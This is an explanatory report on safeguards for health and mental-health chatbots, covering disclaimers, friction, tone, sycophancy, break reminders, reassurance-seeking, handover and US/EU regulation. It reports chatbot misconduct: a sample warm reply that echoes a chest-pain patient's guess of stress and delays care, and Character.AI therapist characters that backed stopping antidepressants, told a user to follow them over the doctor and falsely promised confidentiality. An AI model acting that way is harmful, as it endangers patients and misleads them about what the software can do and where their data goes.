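Routine disclaimers have a similar weakness, because they apply to every answer and so give users no particular reason to doubt the one they are reading. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute raises the question of whether telling users that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect them from their tendency to treat language models as human.

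*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) lists specific limits that a chatbot might state, such as that it isn't a trained professional, can't be physically present, can't check on the user tomorrow or can't call the emergency services. The researchers use the list to classify chatbots' replies to people with suicidal thoughts, and separately record whether a reply connects the limit to a reason for getting help from someone else. "I can't call an ambulance" is much more useful when followed by "so you need to call one".

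These statements are meant to counter therapeutic misconception by naming parts of a clinician's job that the chatbot can't do. The list gives no evidence that they change anyone's behaviour. They might also make the chatbot seem more honest and so increase trust in the rest of its advice, as medical disclaimers did among caregivers when a child's situation was risky.

### Steps that users must complete

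Another approach is to make people do something before they can use an answer, an obstacle designers call "friction". Liao and Sundar's experiment with the chatbot Aida suggests that a compulsory check can reduce belief in false health claims. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reports that friction on social media has reduced mindless scrolling, and that prompts to consider accuracy have improved the quality of the news people share, but that friction has also annoyed users.

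Chen and Gero had 24 people complete short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that added friction:

- One version rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words and kept its replies to about half the length of the prompt.
- Another asked users to draft their own answer before it replied.
- Two hid the reply. Users had to hold down four keys to read one, and the other disappeared again after 15 seconds.
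- The last two wrote only one sentence at a time or replied only with questions.

All six increased the time and effort people needed and made them feel that the finished text was more their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. Friction helped when it made people think about the task and got in the way when it made them spend effort on the interface.

The experiment didn't test whether people noticed errors, and none of its tasks required medical decisions. It does suggest, though, which kinds of friction might suit a medical chatbot. Asking for a fuller description could help, because people in the study by Bean and colleagues often left out important symptoms. But no chatbot should refuse to answer a message like "crushing chest pain" for being too short. Making patients hold down four keys would probably only irritate them.

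Han and colleagues propose that clinics carry out two sets of checks. The first covers the facts, including the evidence, the uncertainty and any reason the treatment might be unsafe. In the second, the patient might repeat the next step in their own words and say whether the advice fits their circumstances. If a patient asks whether a traditional remedy can replace their medicine, the clinician would examine the evidence for the remedy and ask why the patient wants to switch. Higher-risk advice must pass both sets before anyone acts on it, but urgent problems bypass the process.

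Having clinicians review the chatbot's drafts directly addresses the difference between feeling understood and receiving sound advice. Its main drawback is the time it takes clinicians. Han and colleagues warn that a reviewer who merely signs off the drafts can also overtrust the chatbot, so the clinic has to give reviewers enough time and authority to disagree. They also say nobody has validated the approach. Even if it works, it can't protect someone using ChatGPT alone at home.

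### Tone and urgency

Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots*, recommend that chatbots show less empathy when a situation demands clarity and speed, and more when the patient needs emotional support. They argue that higher empathy scores aren't always desirable, because too much emotional cushioning may make a message harder to understand, and softening replies to seem empathetic may play down the urgency of a situation.

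This is an argument from the paper's discussion section, not a result. Eight dental specialists rated three chatbots' answers to 14 questions about disorders of the jaw joint and the muscles around it. None of the questions described an emergency, and the study didn't test whether patients understood the answers.

Jafarnia and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice in their study of melanoma. They recommend that chatbots open with empathy and provide it in all contexts. They also recommend follow-up questions, plain language, credible sources and clear medical boundaries. They compiled this list of best practices by examining what distinguished the more empathetic of 75 replies, as scored by two medical students. The list therefore shows how a chatbot might score higher on empathy, but not whether patients would be better off.

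There is good reason to want empathy in all contexts, because the chatbots responded warmly to a patient who said she was worried about her cancer spreading but often failed to recognise distress behind a factual question. For example, someone who asks whether her genes contributed to her melanoma may be frightened that her sister may also develop it.

The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. The melanoma patients were asking about fears and side effects that they would live with for months, so an extra sentence of sympathy wouldn't delay anything important. A chatbot can also acknowledge fear in an emergency, but the urgency should determine how much it says about the fear and what it says first. In both cases, the medical advice should stay the same with or without the sympathy.

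Suppose a woman of 58 writes that her chest has felt tight for half an hour and her left arm aches. She says she is scared and asks whether it's only stress. A warm but dangerous reply might read:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. You must be so scared. You've had such a hard week, so it makes sense that your body is reacting. You're probably right that it's stress. Some slow breathing might help, and if you don't feel better by the morning, you might want to speak to a doctor. I'm always here if you need me.

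A safer version would be:

> Call your local emergency number now. Chest tightness with an aching arm can be a sign of a heart attack, and only a medical assessment can show whether it is. It's understandable to be frightened. Don't drive yourself to hospital. This chatbot can't call an ambulance or check on you, so please make the call before you write back.

The most important change is putting the action first. The warm reply doesn't mention a doctor until its fourth sentence, and then says only that contacting one "might be worth" doing in the morning. A frightened person may stop reading before that, or think it is fine to wait.

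The rewrite also removes the explanation about stress. The first reply repeated the woman's own guess as a probable diagnosis, which is sycophancy. The new reply gives the reason for calling without arguing about her week. It also omits the breathing exercise, because feeling calmer could make her think the danger has passed.

The revision replaces two claims about the chatbot's emotions with one sentence about fear, which describes her situation without pretending that anyone shares it. Jafarnia and colleagues would presumably put this sentence first, which would barely delay the rest of the reply if it stayed that short. The greater danger in the original is the false reassurance that follows the sympathy.

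Finally, the revision replaces "I'm always here" with a specific statement of what the software can't do and what she must therefore do herself. The original line invites her to come back to the chatbot and may suggest that something is watching over her. The revision also adds advice about driving, because someone who accepts that she needs help might otherwise drive herself.

Some people who receive such a reply won't be having a heart attack, and they may face a long wait and a large bill. That is acceptable when the symptoms fit a heart attack, but the same reply would be excessive for a young man whose chest hurts only when he presses on a bruised rib. *Position* (2025) argues that overcautious health answers from language models are themselves dangerous, partly because they can worsen health anxiety. It cites research in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after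 checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt more relieved.

The rewrite is untested. Researchers could show people the original, the rewrite and a version of the rewrite that begins with the sentence about fear, then ask what they would do and how soon. Comparing responses to the two rewrites would help show whether opening with empathy does harm in an emergency.

### Training against sycophancy

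Changing a chatbot's tone wouldn't by itself stop it from agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Letters to Strangers, a mental health organisation, describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophancy increased trust even when the researchers controlled for tone.

Besides giving automated judges clearer instructions, developers could change when they collect people's preferences. According to Kirk and colleagues, companies usually collect them after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking chatbot seems most appealing. Ratings from people who had used a model for several weeks would depend less on that first impression. But people might like a chatbot's agreement for longer than they like its jokes and invented experiences.

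Reducing sycophancy may also make a model colder, as happened in the *FIGS* tests, or make it overcorrect. A patient who insists that her breathlessness isn't anxiety may be right, and a model that has learned to resist its users might dismiss her. Maurich Novelli and colleagues add that unless developers address why people seek validation from machines, better training may only shift the problem. Someone who wants agreement can switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

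### Breaks and session limits

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. In an example shown in Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*, users see a message that they have been chatting for a while, followed by the question "is this a good time for a break?" ChatGPT had rarely raised the subject unprompted before then. In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, an automated classifier gave ChatGPT's text conversations an average score of 0.47 for empathetic responses but only 0.006 for suggesting limits on AI use.

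No published trial seems to have tested whether prompts to take a break reduce dependence. OpenAI says it measures success by return visits, not time spent in a session, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). That measure wouldn't show whether the prompts reduce dependence, because a lonely user who accepts every suggested break and comes back every night would count as a success.

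The nearest evidence comes from a much longer break. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants, for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't measurably change.

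Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the break ended, the group that took it was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

This shows that a break can bring people back into contact with each other, but a prompt that someone dismisses in a second is a far weaker intervention. The participants also differed from the people break prompts are meant to protect. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and all were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone who depended on it for comfort might have refused. The break reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, but its effect did not vary with how long they used AI each day. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a limit based on daily minutes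 could miss many people who would benefit from a break.

Another reason to limit session length is that long conversations may be less safe. The American Psychiatric Association's *Taki a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots* mentions some evidence linking extended conversations to more adverse events, and suggests that a chatbot's safeguards probably weaken as a conversation gets longer. But people in crisis may also talk for longer, so length may not be what causes the adverse events. If weakening safeguards are the problem, starting a new conversation might solve it without sending the user away.

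Chen and Gero considered making users wait a long time for each reply but dropped the idea because it risked feeling punitive. Locking users out would be worse for someone in distress at three in the morning. Any strict limit needs an exception for emergencies, preferably with a person available to take over.

### Repeated reassurance-seeking

Ahmed warns that even correct reassurance can reinforce obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains why a chatbot may interfere with treatment. In exposure therapy, a patient faces something frightening without performing the usual ritual, and learns that the expected disaster doesn't happen. This requires some delay and uncertainty, which the paper calls "therapeutic friction". Relatives provide it when they get tired of answering requests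 for reassurance, but a chatbot can answer at once, as often as the patient asks, and in words that fit the fear exactly.

*Reassurance Robots* (2026) analyses more than 25 posts by people with OCD about compulsions involving AI, and many of the writers wanted help to stop. One writer thought that friends saw them as better "since I stopped annoying them", so the friends no longer had the chance to notice that anything was wrong.

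A chatbot could look for repeated questions about the same worry. If someone asks whether touching a door handle could give them HIV, it would answer plainly the first time. By the fifth time that evening, it could point out the repetition, decline to reassure them again and suggest following the plan they made with their therapist. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a test in which a simulated user with OCD keeps asking for reassurance and evaluators check whether the chatbot gently limits it.

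A simpler rule is that chatbots should never promise complete safety. In the simulated conversations in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), models most often overstepped clinical boundaries by giving absolute reassurance or promising zero risk. The paper recommends making the avoidance of guarantees a core clinical limit. "That's very unlikely" is also more accurate than "you're definitely fine". Models overstepped less often in English than in Chinese, so a company that tested its chatbot only in English could overestimate its safety.

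None of this evidence shows that detection helps patients. Zaboski and colleagues say no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. Their framework is for clinicians and researchers, not a feature of a chatbot. They also warn that friction isn't therapeutic in itself and that an environment that never answers would be no better.

False alarms could be dangerous. A person may ask about a stomach ache five times because it is getting worse, so a detector that only counts questions could withhold advice as the problem becomes urgent. To avoid this, the detector would have to check for new or worsening symptoms each time. It would also need to store a detailed record of the person's fears, and would still have no record of what they had asked another chatbot.

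### Handover to a responsible human

Detecting a problem is of little use unless the chatbot can respond to it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, recommends using chatbots as a bridge to human support. It suggests that systems watch for repeated disclosures of a crisis, sustained avoidance of other people, and constant use of AI to manage emotions instead of healthier ways of coping. The aim is to let people keep using the chatbot without making it solely responsible for their care.

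In a full handover, the chatbot would connect the person to a named clinician or service and, with their permission, pass on a summary. If it only gives them a helpline number, they still have to make the call and explain everything again. Purpose-built services with clinicians on staff can arrange a full handover much more easily than a general-purpose chatbot. Han and colleagues would require the human to have enough time, competence, authority and information to act. A nurse who receives 200 automated alerts in a shift has little time for each patient.

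Patients may also hide suicidal thoughts if they expect the chatbot to report them, and those who do describe their despair may feel rejected again if it suddenly refers them to someone else. The chatbot could reduce that risk by explaining what will happen during the handover and continuing the conversation until a person answers.

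## What laws and developers already require

Few of these safeguards are compulsory. The strictest rules apply to medical devices, and regulators don't treat the chatbots most people consult about their health as medical devices. Newer laws require some chatbots to say they are machines or to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but almost none restrict how caring a chatbot may sound.

### Why ChatGPT is not a medical device

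In both the US and the EU, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on the purpose for which its maker offers it. Suppose a man asks two chatbots about his swollen, sore calf, and both tell him it's a pulled muscle. One is ChatGPT, and the other is an app that its maker advertises as a way to check for blood clots. The app would almost certainly count as a medical device, while ChatGPT so far has not.

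In the US, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and its *General Wellness* (2026) explains that the law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Small differences in wording can decide whether the FDA's wellness policy covers an app. A company can claim that its app helps people manage stress, or that it tracks sleep and exercise as part of a lifestyle that "may help living well with anxiety". The policy no longer applies if the company claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA adds that being covered by the policy doesn't mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

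A separate exemption covers some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Makers of consumer chatbots can't rely on it, because software that supports the decisions of patients and caregivers is "generally device territory", according to the CITI Program, a training organisation. They rely instead on stating what their products are intended for. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement doesn't bind the FDA, because US regulations let the agency infer a product's intended use from its design and the way a company sells it. But commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

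Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software also depends on its intended purpose, which is what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just because people use it for health care. If a manufacturer offers software for diagnosis or therapy, an independent body usually has to assess it before it goes on sale, and the EU's AI Act adds further obligations.

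*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that companies can avoid review by marketing a product as nonclinical even when it assesses symptoms or gives treatment advice. It says regulators should look at what a system enables people to do, not how its maker describes it. The two calf chatbots would then be treated alike. This approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can attempt almost any medical task, because testing it on all of them would take far longer than testing an app that checks for blood clots. The paper suggests making oversight stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe, more urgent and harder to reverse, which would at least give regulators a place to start.

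### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency's latest position is in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy. Guidance on the clinical evidence needed for digital mental health devices is listed as "under construction", with no publication date.

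Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's discussion paper, which proposes judging risk on two scales. The first covers what the device does, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to taking action itself with or without a clinician's supervision. For example, a risk score for heart disease is information, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action. The second scale covers how much harm a wrong output could do.

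On the first scale, "Call your local emergency number now" ranks as riskier than "You're probably right that it's stress". For a woman with a tight chest and an aching arm, the reassurance is the dangerous reply, and regulators would have to use the second scale to recognise this. Neither scale measures how caring the chatbot sounds. The FDA suggests testing devices' communication as well as their medical knowledge, and it could choose to include the effects of a warm manner in such a test.

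The paper also addresses long conversations. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering how to assess software that gradually moves from giving information to directing what a patient does, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice any less directive. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT at first recommended seeing a doctor but later stopped. Testing only single replies would miss that change.

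For devices already in use, the FDA suggests repeating the tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declines in performance. These checks could reveal that a model has become more sycophantic, but they would be much less likely to reveal emotional dependence, because a transcript doesn't show whether the patient has stopped seeing friends. The proposals concern medical devices, so they would not cover ChatGPT unless the FDA changed its view of what ChatGPT is for.

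Some patients can already use generative AI therapy through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from a company that makes its own mental health app, notes that the pilot covers depression and anxiety and that its devices must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised treatment. This requirement doesn't specify how sympathetic the voice should be, but it should give every patient a clinician who can take over, which a person confiding in ChatGPT may not have.

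### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that users are told clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists health care chatbots and AI companions among the systems covered. Companies must also take account of children, older people and people with disabilities if they are likely to use the chatbot. According to Mondaq (2026), breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Some companies had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but that delay did not apply to the duty to inform users.

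According to the non-binding guidelines, this duty is meant to help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust". That is almost exactly the problem of overtrust, but the law addresses it only by requiring that people be told they are talking to an AI. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI complies even if it then says how worried it is about the user. The Act also sets no interval for repeating the notice, and it requires none if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person.

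The duty does not cover replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent. If a doctor checks a chatbot's draft, keeps its sympathetic opening line and sends it under her own name, this part of the Act doesn't require her to mention AI. The patient may then think the sympathy came from her when she only approved it, though she has at least taken responsibility for the advice.

The European Commission points out that companies can't use disclosure as a defence for manipulation. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if this leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI that distorts people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation,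 if significant harm is likely.

A chatbot that says "That sounds frightening" doesn't meet this test. A stronger case would be a chatbot designed to persuade a sick user that it will be heartbroken if he consults a doctor instead. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the technique was deliberately manipulative and changed his decision, and that serious harm was likely. Most of the dependence that researchers have measured, such as feeling sad when a conversation ends, would fall far short of that standard. The law also doesn't name loneliness among the vulnerabilities that companies may not exploit.

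The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A hospital that used a phone agent to detect distress in patients' voices would have to inform those patients, under a duty described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The rules do not cover a chatbot that infers distress from typed words. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons.

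### US state laws

Several US states passed laws on companion or therapy chatbots in 2025. The table gives their main provisions as enacted.

| Law and starting date | What it requires or bans | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, November 2025 | A notice that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours; a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | Warmth and total time spent |
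| California's SB 243, January 2026 | A notice if a reasonable person could think the companion was human; a crisis procedure; reminders to take a break every three hours for users known to be minors | Warmth, and breaks for adults |
| California's AB 489, January 2026 | No wording that implies a licensed health professional is providing the care | Expert-sounding advice that makes no such claim |
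| Utah's HB 452, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must identify themselves as AI before first use, after a week's absence and when asked | Most general-purpose chatbots |
| Nevada's AB 406, July 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care | Emotional support under another name |
| Illinois's therapy law, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions | Chatbots that nobody offers as therapy |

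The companion laws can apply to general-purpose chatbots more easily than device law can, because they define a companion largely by what it does. California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's includes remembering earlier sessions and raising emotional matters unprompted. ChatGPT can do much of this, regardless of how OpenAI describes it. New York's definition also gives companies an incentive to have their chatbots stop asking how users feel, since they could try to avoid the law that way. That change might help users who are becoming dependent more than the reminders do.

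The laws in Nevada and Illinois depend much more on how a company presents its product. Companies in Illinois may not sell a chatbot as a therapist, but people there can still tell ChatGPT about a divorce every night and receive the same comfort. These laws mainly address therapeutic misconception by stopping companies from encouraging it with a professional title, but a chatbot can also encourage it by seeming attentive and remembering last week's conversation.

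The crisis procedures are the closest these laws come to requiring a handover, and they apply only to suicide and self-harm. A company could comply fully even if its chatbot told a man with a blood clot in his lungs not to worry. The procedures also don't require a full handover, because the chatbot only has to refer the user to a service such as a helpline.

### What developers say they do

Developers have set themselves some rules that go further than the law, especially on emotional dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with a section on users' real-world ties. The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets Claude give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person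 having other good sources of support.

These rules don't require chatbots to be colder. Anthropic's calls for the model to express care as a way of encouraging people to look for support elsewhere, which might work better than bluntly reminding them that they aren't talking to anyone. Véliz would still object, because the model would appear to care.

In October 2025, OpenAI also published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two US consumer groups, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at about that time, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people. The true number could be much higher, because OpenAI could only count attachment that was visible in conversations. Someone who asks for reassurance about a mole every evening but never mentions being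 attached to ChatGPT might not be counted.

In the same publication, OpenAI reported testing its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. An updated version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's own standard for model behavior in 97% of them, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also chose the conversations and graded the replies automatically. An improvement this large suggests that training can change how a model responds to a dependent user, but the test doesn't show that anyone became less dependent.

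In a 2025 analysis by Anthropic, 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional matters such as relationship advice or coaching, and fewer than 0.5% involved companionship or role-play. The analysis counted conversations rather than people, so it can't show how many users keep coming back for comfort. In December 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but did so in only 86% of longer test conversations. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these figures describe past behaviour.

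OpenAI has mostly followed its users' wishes on how warm ChatGPT should be. After users complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 was too formal, it made the model friendlier, adding touches such as "Good question", and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests. It later let users turn ChatGPT's warmth up or down. Someone who finds a chatbot's sympathy insincere can now reduce it, but the people most attached to a warm chatbot are probably the least likely to do so.

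Anthropic and OpenAI do not promise on their product pages that a clinician will take over from the chatbot. Anthropic says Claude is designed to acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals for personal guidance, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as supporting medical care, not replacing it.

A company's rules protect users only if the company enforces them. Character.AI's terms forbade characters that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters easily found characters that presented themselves as therapists or psychiatrists. They held a long conversation with each of five popular ones, posing as a user who wanted to stop taking antidepressants. The characters discouraged this at first, but two later supported it and wrote personalised plans for reducing the dose. One of those two told the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. All five also said the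 conversation was confidential, although the terms let the company share users' data with third parties.
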